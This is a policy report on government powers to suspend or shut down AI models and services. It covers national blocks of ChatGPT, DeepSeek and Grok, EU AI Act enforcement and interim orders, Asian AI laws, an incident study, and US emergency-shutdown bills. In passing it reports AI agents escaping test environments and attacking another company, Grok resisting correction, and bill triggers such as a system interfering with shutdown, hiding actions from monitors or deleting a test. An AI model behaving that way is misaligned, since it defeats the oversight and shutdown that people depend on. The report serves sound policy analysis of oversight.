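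Throughout the suspension, programmers in Italy could also still use rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology. ChatGPT was only four months old, and far fewer businesses relied on it than now rely on frontier models. The Italian figures are therefore probably a low estimate of what suspending a leading model would cost today (*C* in the rough rule for suspensions).

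### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that quickly became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, where it stored them and whether it used them for training. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante called this reply completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

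The order resembled the one against ChatGPT, but DeepSeek did not cooperate as OpenAI had. It denied that the Garante had any authority over it, so the two did not negotiate conditions for restoring the service like those of April 2023. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order, but people who had installed it could still use it, and the website reportedly kept working for at least some users.

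South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission used a softer measure and got more cooperation from DeepSeek. It recommended that the company pause new downloads while bringing the service into line with Korean privacy law. DeepSeek agreed, admitted that it had paid too little attention to that law, and appointed a local representative. The app was removed from Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February. People could still use the website or an app they had already downloaded, but the commission advised them not to enter personal information.

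In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the text of users' requests, which went to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending the requests there and revised its privacy policy. The app returned on 28 April, after 72 days. The pause protected people who had not yet installthe app but did little for existing users, whose data were already leaving the country.

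Neither authority suspended the model. DeepSeek had published the weights, and Microsoft had added the model to its cloud catalogue the day before the Italian order. A company in Milan could run a copy on its own computers without sending anything to China. Leaving the model available made sense for a privacy measure, because the complaint was about where DeepSeek sent the data, but such a measure would have been useless against a dangerous ability in the model.

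In June 2025, after DeepSeek had declined to withdraw its app from German app stores, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The two companies then had to assess the report, which left private firms rather than a public authority to decide whether the app stayed available.

### Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

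The next suspensions were over images generated by an AI model. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of X's owner xAI, to alter photographs so that women appeared undressed or in revealing clothes. Grok posted many of the results publicly, and some showed children.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026. Its communications ministry described sexual deepfakes made without consent as a serious violation of human rights and summoned X to explain itself. Malaysia followed the next day. Its regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices demanding effective safeguards, and judged their replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines announced its own block on 15 January. All three governments imposed their blocks through local internet providers, which they could direct without xAI's cooperation.

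The blocks did not stop all access to Grok. In Malaysia, the provider's address system stopped directing users to Grok's website, but people could get around this by changing a setting or using a VPN. Grok's account on X also still answered some users there. Blocking all of X would have closed that route, but it would have cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the images.

xAI had by then begun to restrict the image tool. It first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics thought inadequate, and in mid-January announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The Philippines restored access on 21 January after xAI promised to remove the disputed functions. Malaysia did so on 23 January, saying that X had put the required safeguards in place. Indonesia waited until 1 February, accepted written commitments from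 X, and warned that it would block Grok again if the violations resumed.

Britain and the European Commission opened formal investigations in the same month but left Grok online. The blocks were only one source of pressure on xAI, and it is hard to say how much they contributed to the changes. But the governments that blocked Grok acted quickly, and each gave xAI a condition it could meet.

### How the orders reached foreign companies

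| Case | How the authority enforced it | What was restricted | What remained available | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Meta | Daily fine, later annulled; then an Irish order | Behavioural advertising without consent | Facebook and Instagram | Three months, then an EEA-wide ban |
| Italy, ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked users itself | ChatGPT in Italy | Other products using OpenAI's models | About four weeks |
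| Italy, DeepSeek | Order to the company, which disputed its authority | Processing of Italian users' data | Installed apps; copies of the model | No fixed end |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | Recommendation that the company accepted | New downloads | Installed apps and the website | 72 days |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, Grok | Local internet providers | Local access to Grok | Access by VPN; partly, Grok on X | From under a week to 22 days |

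Compliance seems to have depended more on the company's wish to keep doing business in the country than on the legal form of the order. OpenAI obeyed a provisional order within about a day, and DeepSeek accepted a Korean recommendation that it could have refused. Meta did not comply on time with Datatilsynet's ban, even though the ban named its Norwegian subsidiary. If a company refuses to cooperate, the authority has to turn to app stores and internet providers, which can restrict access to the service but cannot fix it.

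None of these authorities switched off a model directly, but the US order of June 2026 had that effect because Anthropic was under American jurisdiction and could not separate foreign users from the rest. The others controlled only access from their own territory, and whether that was enough depended on where the harm arose. Italy could protect Italians' conversations by keeping them out of ChatGPT. Malaysia could stop many people in Malaysia from using Grok, but someone in another country could still upload a Malaysian woman's photograph, and only xAI could prevent the model from altering it.

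## Which AI laws in force let a government suspend a model or service?

The European Union, Vietnam, South Korea and China have AI laws that let an authority order a company to stop a system or service. Only the EU's law also covers the underlying general-purpose model. On 2 August 2026, about seven weeks after the US government's letter to Anthropic, the European Commission gained the power to restrict or recall such models. The Commission is not known to have used this power.

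### From an alert to a recall

The EU AI Act has separate rules for systems and for models. A system is something people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and it often runs on another company's general-purpose model. Under *Article 88*, only the Commission can enforce the rules for models, through its AI Office. A national authority worried about a model can ask the Commission to act but cannot use the AI Act against the model itself. Data protection authorities still have the powers that Italy used against ChatGPT.

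The Commission can learn of a danger from companies' own reports, from the public, or through its reporting tool for whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It has also recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model.

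According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk, meaning that it is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Suspicion is a low standard, but a simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that means 31 votes, which could be hard to collect over a weekend. The AI Office can also open an inquiry without an alert.

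The Commission would normally begin by asking the company for documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office can then test the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this testing if the information provided is not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk.

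The European Commission set out the details of these tests in July, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and as much access as the company gives its own employees, so the testers need not rely on the developer's results. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, so the company cannot tune the model to the tests. Outside experts may do the work, but the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in the previous 12 months.

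Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for restriction, withdrawal or recall, although these are more severe. Read literally, it lets the Commission request a recall without having evaluated the model. A court would probably still expect good evidence, because EU law requires such measures to be proportionate.

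The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make those promises binding and close the matter. Lutnick similarly ended the US suspension in June by accepting promises from Anthropic, but the Commission would have to adopt a formal decision.

| Step | What the law requires | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that the model meets the criteria for systemic risk | None |
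| Information request | A need for the information to assess compliance | Set in each request |
| Evaluation | Too little information, or a systemic risk to investigate | None; the Commission sets a deadline for access |
| Measures to reduce a risk | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Necessary and appropriate | None |
| Interim measures | Urgent risk of serious damage, and a breach of the Act on first examination | None |
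| Fine | An intentional or negligent breach | At least 21 days for the company to reply |

The Commission could go through the early steps in days, since none has a minimum length, but a careful evaluation is likely to take weeks or months. Article 94 also gives companies a right to be heard, borrowed from the EU's general rules on product checks. They normally get at least ten working days to respond, but in urgent cases the authority may act first and hear the company afterwards.

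Article 93 calls the measure a request, but a company that ignores it risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Meta's 2023 revenue of about $135 billion, the cap would be about $4 billion, some 500 times what Norway's daily fine could have cost Meta. The model still stays online until the company acts. Perez found no AI law in force that covers the servers a system runs on, so the Commission could not use the Act to order a cloud host to cut off a developer that refused.

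An order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model also affects only its availability on the market, so it might not cover internal use, such as the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July.

For models that pose a systemic risk, the Commission also relies on a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also promise to report serious incidents, within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The reports could give the Commission early evidence for an order of its own, but under the code the company decides whether the risk is acceptable.

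### Can the Commission act before the facts are settled?

The Commission added interim orders in Article 5(3) of the July regulation, which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Articles 90 to 93 of the Act do not mention such orders. The Commission may now order urgent measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings against a company. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a "prima facie finding" that the company has broken the Act, meaning a breach appears likely on first examination.

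This clause comes closer than anything else in the Act to an emergency suspension power over frontier models, and it seems to have attracted little attention. PPC Land's trade press article *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* mentions the draft version, but Perez's survey of stopping powers omits the clause.

The Commission would have trouble using this power against a danger that is nobody's fault. Suppose researchers discover that a hypothetical model, Larch 4, can break into water utilities in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. The risk would be urgent, but the developer, Larch Systems, might not have broken any rule. The Commission could argue that a developer whose safeguards fail this badly has not met its duty to reduce systemic risks. That argument would be stronger if the company had ignored warnings, as US officials said Anthropic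 had.

A company could also challenge the clause itself. The Act lets the Commission make detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Keeping a model off the market goes well beyond procedural detail, so a court might find that the Commission had given itself a power that legislators had not. The Commission's best answer is probably that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the interim order is just a faster way to do so.

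What happens to a company that disobeys an interim measure is also unclear. Article 101 lists the conduct that can lead to a fine, including ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, but does not mention interim measures under the July regulation. The Commission could still fine the company for the original breach, or make a parallel request under Article 93. But Norway lost its daily fine against Meta because of a similar gap in its penalty rules, and the Commission would do better to settle the point before it needs the power.

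The Commission must put its emergency measures on food and consumer products before a committee of member states within about two weeks. Interim orders against AI models and restrictions under Article 93 have no such deadline and no expiry date. The July regulation also does not require the Commission to publish an interim order or notify authorities outside the EU.

### The first months of enforcement

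So far the Commission has requested information from AI companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

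The safety requests followed incidents in which AI agents had left their test environments. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time companies got their most advanced models under control, and the Commission pointed out that it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. The Commission is building its own secure facilities for testing models. Until they are ready, an independent emergency evaluation would depend heavily on outside experts and the developer's own equipment.

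*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. No interim order, recall or alert from the scientific panel is publicly known. The July attack on Hugging Face was serious, but Hugging Face had detected and stopped it before the Commission's powers began, so the Commission had no ongoing attack to halt.

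### National bans on AI systems

Articles 79 to 83 of the Act cover AI systems and work much like the EU's rules for dangerous products. Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority evaluates a system it has reason to think presents a risk. If the system breaks the Act, the authority tells the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, or less if other EU product law sets a shorter limit. If the operator does not do enough in that time, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include banning the system from the national market.

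The authority then has to notify the Commission and the other member states without undue delay. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they have three months to object, or 30 days if the system does something the Act prohibits. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too. If someone objects, the Commission consults the authority and the operator, then decides whether the measure is justified within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. If the Commission upholds the measure, every member state must restrict the system; otherwise, the country that imposed it has to withdraw it.

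A national authority could therefore ban a system about three weeks after finding a breach, but a contested ban might take another six months to cover the whole Union. The national ban stays in force during that time, whereas a data protection authority's urgent order under Article 66 of the GDPR lapses after three months unless something replaces it.

The rules are weaker for a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Under Article 82, a national authority can make the operator of such a high-risk system remove the danger. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and medical devices. The Commission then decides whether the measure is justified and may propose others, but Perez notes that other member states do not have to follow. New faults are quite likely to be found in systems that have passed all their checks, and a country that finds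 one may have to persuade the other member states one by one. Missing paperwork is easier to deal with, because Article 83 lets an authority restrict or recall a high-risk system whose documents or safety marking are not in order.

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. Companies can hardly breach these duties before they begin, so until then Article 79 is useful mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of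 the transparency rules. The Omnibus did not change the Commission's Article 93 power over models.

It also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. If Grok's image tool produced such images again, European regulators would have a direct ground for stopping it, which they lacked in January. The AI Office would probably act, rather than a national authority. It handles systems made by the same company as the underlying model, as 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains, and systems built into very large online platforms. Grok meets both conditions, and ChatGPT and Claude meet the first. National authorities handle other products, such as a recruitment tool that one company builds on another's model. They can order the tool's maker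 to withdraw it, but the model will keep running for everyone else.

The Act also requires some private companies to stop systems themselves. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think normal use presents a risk, and the system must have a "stop" button or something similar. Perez points out that no public authority may press the button, and that users will judge the risk using instructions written by the system's maker.

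### Vietnam and South Korea

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, separates the company's duty to stop a system from the government's power to do so more clearly than any other national law in Perez's survey. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Government agencies can also require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail in its duties. Article 12 does not limit how long a temporary suspension may last.

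The agencies can use Article 12 only after a serious incident. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, Article 35 lets the responsible authority suspend or end their operation if it determines that they risk causing serious harm. That power lasts only while older systems are being brought into compliance, a period of 18 months in healthcare, education and finance and 12 months in other sectors. During that period, Vietnam can stop an old system because of a predicted danger but must wait for an incident before stopping a new one. Legislators may have reasoned that new systems would comply with the law from the start, but a new frontier model is more likely to have undiscovered dangers.

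South Korea has had an emergency shutdown provision since 2020, in Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, a general law on digital technology. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

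This is a good trigger for an emergency power because it does not require an earlier incident or a breach of the law, and does not depend on the company's own assessment. But it covers only physical harm, so it would not apply to an AI system emptying bank accounts. The law does not require anyone to build a shutdown function, though the science minister may publish standards for one and recommend that companies adopt them. Because any agency head can make the request, no particular agency has to prepare for it. Perez doubts that the arrangement could cope with a real emergency.

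South Korea's newer AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, does not solve these problems. The science minister must investigate before ordering a company to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties, and can fine a company that disobeys the order. The Act mentions emergency shutdown only once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it, so agencies can already demand a shutdown while the methods are still being developed.

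### Service suspensions and emergency planning in China

Chinese regulators can suspend AI services under rules written mainly to control information. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the fault, for example by retraining the model. If a provider breaks the rules, regulators can warn it, criticise it publicly or order corrections. If it refuses to make them, or if "the circumstances are serious", regulators must order it to suspend the service.

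Perez describes suspension as the last step in an escalation. It would normally work that way, but the reference to serious circumstances seems to let regulators skip the earlier steps. They can also have foreign services blocked by technical means. They have influence before launch too because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, providers whose services could sway public opinion must register them and pass a security assessment. A Chinese company that defied a suspension would also put its next approval at risk.

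A second set of rules has applied since July 2026 to chatbots that imitate human companions. If a provider discovers a major security threat, it must limit the service's functions or stop the service, and keep the relevant records. Perez found no other law in force that specifies which records to keep when a system stops, although investigators would need them to work out what went wrong. App stores must also refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Regulators can order a provider to stop the service if it refuses to make corrections, but the fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) even when people's lives or health are harmed.

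China also includes AI in its general emergency planning. According to Zhang and colleagues, its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and recovery. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, published guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that providers automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

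Officials who suspend a service would have a plan for before and after the suspension, including for recovery, which most AI laws ignore. But the guidelines are advice to companies and give regulators no new power to stop a model. Zhang and colleagues argue that the rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. They want regulators to make developers test for dangerous abilities and commit to what they will do if a model has them. These tests and commitments would also help with suspension, since a regulator could act on a test result that both sides had already agreed was serious.

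### Britain and other countries without such a power

The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez, so ministers have no AI-specific power to suspend a model. They would have to persuade the developer to suspend it or use a law written for another purpose, such as data protection law. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced testers of frontier models, reported 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action. The institute can warn ministers and developers but cannot order a suspension.

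Many countries are in a similar position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 countries where no frontier developer is based. It found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and that almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI could act on their results. Outside the EU, none of the countries required developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions covered uses of AI systems almost four times as often as their capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait for someone to misuse a system before they can act.

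Perez lists Australia, Canada, India and Singapore among the other countries without a binding AI statute. Japan has one, but it contains no power to halt a system. In the United States, the bills before Congress would create such a power, but none has passed. California's AI Transparency Act requires private companies to cut off access in one narrow case. If a licensee disables an AI system's ability to label AI-generated content, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out.

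### How rare are stopping powers?

These laws contain all seven binding stop requirements that Perez found in forty AI governance instruments. He counted a provision if it let an authority order a halt, required a company to carry one out, or required systems to have a way to be halted. He left out measures against individual users, such as closing an account. Only three of the seven, from the EU, Vietnam and South Korea, provide for stopping a running system, and in the EU only private companies can do it. The other four mostly provide for stopping a service or a particular use.

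The count of seven out of forty makes such powers look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and eleven are technical standards, company policies and voluntary principles that could hardly bind anyone. If the chatbot laws are counted as one entry and the eleven are left out, seven of seventeen have a binding stop requirement. Some of the seven may not work in an emergency. California's concerns labels, China's were designed around content, and South Korea's depends on a function that nobody is required to build.

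In Perez's study of 1,213 AI incidents, nothing stopped the AI system in 80% of cases, which gives some idea of how often anyone uses a power to stop one. He started with the 1,480 entries in the May 2026 version of the public AI Incident Database, set aside 80 to develop his coding rules, and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classified the incidents independently of each other.

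Administrative orders stopped the system in just under 5% of the cases, but Perez defined a stop strictly. When a security robot ran into a small child at a California shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez counted this as no stop because the harm was already done. Some of the 80% of cases counted as no stop therefore ended in a withdrawal that would have protected the next person.

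Perez found no case in which stopping the system would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, either the technology or the legal authority to stop it was missing. The two categories are hard to tell apart because a case could fit either one if a company could have switched off its own system but had no duty to. The two models classified 273 such cases differently.

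The finding that legal authority was usually missing depends heavily on Perez's rule that deepfakes and similar content count as legal gaps. Claude cited the rule in 331 of the 506 legal gaps, and excluding those cases leaves 175 legal gaps and 126 technical ones. The missing element was legal far more often in cases of economic harm (92%) than in cases of physical harm (20%), where the technology usually did not exist.

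The coding was fairly uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped a system and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible. He also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which they had agreed, and changed five. The share of incidents without a stop was 80% when he resolved close calls against his own argument and 86% when he resolved them in its favor. That share is therefore much more robust than the split between legal and technical gaps.

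More independent systems were stopped more often, from 18% of simple tools to 32% of autonomous systems, though the models were less reliable at judging autonomy. Most of the autonomous systems were probably vehicles and robots, which transport regulators have long had the power to take off the road. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped or corrected. One was a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco, and the other was Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Perez used the May 2026 version of the database, which includes neither the suspension of Fable 5 nor the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

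## What emergency powers would the bills before the US Congress create?

Four proposals in Congress, none of which has passed, would give federal officials explicit legal power to stop a frontier model. The most detailed is section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with two cosponsors from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, from the same day, is shorter and would apply only after something had gone wrong. The MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act followed at the start of December.

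### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the power includes internal use, an order could have applied to the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The power would cover any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of the developer's revenue.

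A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that the emergency power applies only above this threshold. The Secretary could not use section 8 to stop a model that was about to steal $200 million from bank customers, for example.

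The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk loosely, as one that is "present or impending." The risk has to exist now or soon, but the harm could be years away. A judge might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent," but the Secretary would still have a fair argument for acting early.

Officials might first hear of a danger from a private assessor. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. If the assessor finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the bill, said in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that such assessors would be accountable for real-world outcomes. The liability rules make this doubtful. Unless it commits wilful misconduct, an assessor is immune from lawsuits over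 a catastrophe it failed to predict. The immunity covers only losses from a risk that materialised, so a developer might still sue over a false alarm. The threat of losing its licence gives the assessor a reason to report dangers, but its risk of being sued comes mostly from reporting them. Employees might also give warnings, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations.

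The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but may overrule that official. If the department has published methods for testing the danger, the Secretary must apply them before making a full finding. The requirement does not apply if the department has published none, which gives it little incentive to publish any. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, objects that the bill sets up the Under Secretary's office in one line of its definitions but gives it a long list of duties.

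### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a hearing of some kind and a chance to correct the problem. If the danger is too imminent for these steps, the Secretary must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the developer the chance to correct the problem.

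Every order must describe the conduct that creates the risk, the restrictions, the deadline for compliance and the criteria for lifting the order. It must also describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary can limit an order to particular users, purposes or channels, or allow the model to run only with a specified safeguard.

The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It also binds anyone who knows of it and takes part in the prohibited deployment, probably including a cloud company that resells the model. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it extends to modified versions and to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer can't avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. But someone who has already downloaded open weights and has no connection with the developer seems to be free to keep using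 them.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer asks on day 10, the decision is due on day 40 and the order lapses on day 45. If it asks on the day it receives the order, the decision is due on day 30 and the order lapses a week later. The Secretary can issue a final order only after ruling on the request, and only while the provisional order is still in force. A ruling made after the provisional order lapsed would therefore come too late to continue the suspension. The Secretary could not then issue a second provisional order without materially different facts.

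A final order requires a written finding, with facts and reasons, and lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as needed, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. Without a renewal, a suspension can last at most 135 days (45 + 90). The Secretary must lift an order early once the developer meets the stated criteria or the risk has passed, and must respond within 14 days to a developer's application to lift it.

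### Who could challenge the order

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the provisional order and give the developer all the information behind it. The clause makes no exception for classified evidence, though officials would probably want one. However, the Secretary makes the final determination and may choose a hearing officer to run the hearing, which weakens the developer's position.

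Independent review would come later, in the federal district court in Washington, DC. No court could block a provisional order before a final order exists, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If a provisional order ended without a final one, courts could never review it in the ordinary way. The court could set aside a final order that was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. It would have to set a timetable within 10 days of the developer's lawsuit, but the order would stay in force unless the court said otherwise.

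Four congressional committees would get a copy of each order within three days and a twice-yearly report on the use of the power. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions where necessary, but would not have to publish provisional orders.

Anyone who violates an order that binds them faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

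### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If an agency used another law for that purpose, its order would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

Officials can now improvise with export law to block a model, but section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would forbid that for the gravest dangers. This would protect developers from another letter like the one Anthropic received in June, but it would also remove a fallback. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).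 Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Section 8 raises the same worry to a lesser degree.

Officials could still improvise restrictions in response to smaller dangers. The clause covers only actions based "in whole or in substantial part" on imminent catastrophic risk, so an official who claimed a lesser danger, or a different one such as foreign espionage, could avoid the hearing, the time limits and the report to Congress. Weaker cases for suspension would therefore get weaker safeguards, when they should get stronger ones. Congress could extend the clause to every restriction based on safety, but it would then need to give officials some emergency power below the 50-person threshold.

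### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models (Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. One supporter of the bill told the BBC that the industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal (*Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*).

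The House bill covers only expensive systems that a company offers to others, and its $500 million revenue threshold applies to the previous calendar year. Read literally, the threshold exempts a new model until the year after it earns that much, even though new models are more likely to have undiscovered faults. The department could probably fix this, because it must update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment.

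The Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order only after determining that one of four kinds of incident has occurred:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

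The last of these is very broad because it requires no harm. A coding agent that deleted a test it had been told to pass might qualify. But the bill gives the Secretary no power to act against a model that is merely likely to help terrorists until someone has died or large sums of money have been lost.

The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began during a test with an unreleased OpenAI model. The department could argue that the agents left the test once they attacked another company's real systems, but if that argument failed, the bill would not cover the breach that prompted it.

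When writing its rules, the department must consider a graduated scheme in which companies can slow a model down, limit access or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the model or shut it down. The scheme also includes moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version, which would help a hospital or power company more than a week's exemption would. The scheme is meant to apply when there is a credible risk of an incident, but the government can give orders only after an incident has happened.

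An order must be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing it. The company must preserve the weights, notify users and confirm that it has complied. The department checks compliance by audit or inspection. It could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an order, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure, but it must hold a hearing first.

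The company has 48 hours to petition the department for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The department has five days to answer, and if it doesn't answer in that time, the petition counts as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order has no expiry date, and the department does not have to set criteria for lifting it. If a company needs three months to repair a fault, these deadlines will have passed, and it will have no formal way to ask for the order to be lifted.

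### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two proposals with a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation scheme for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

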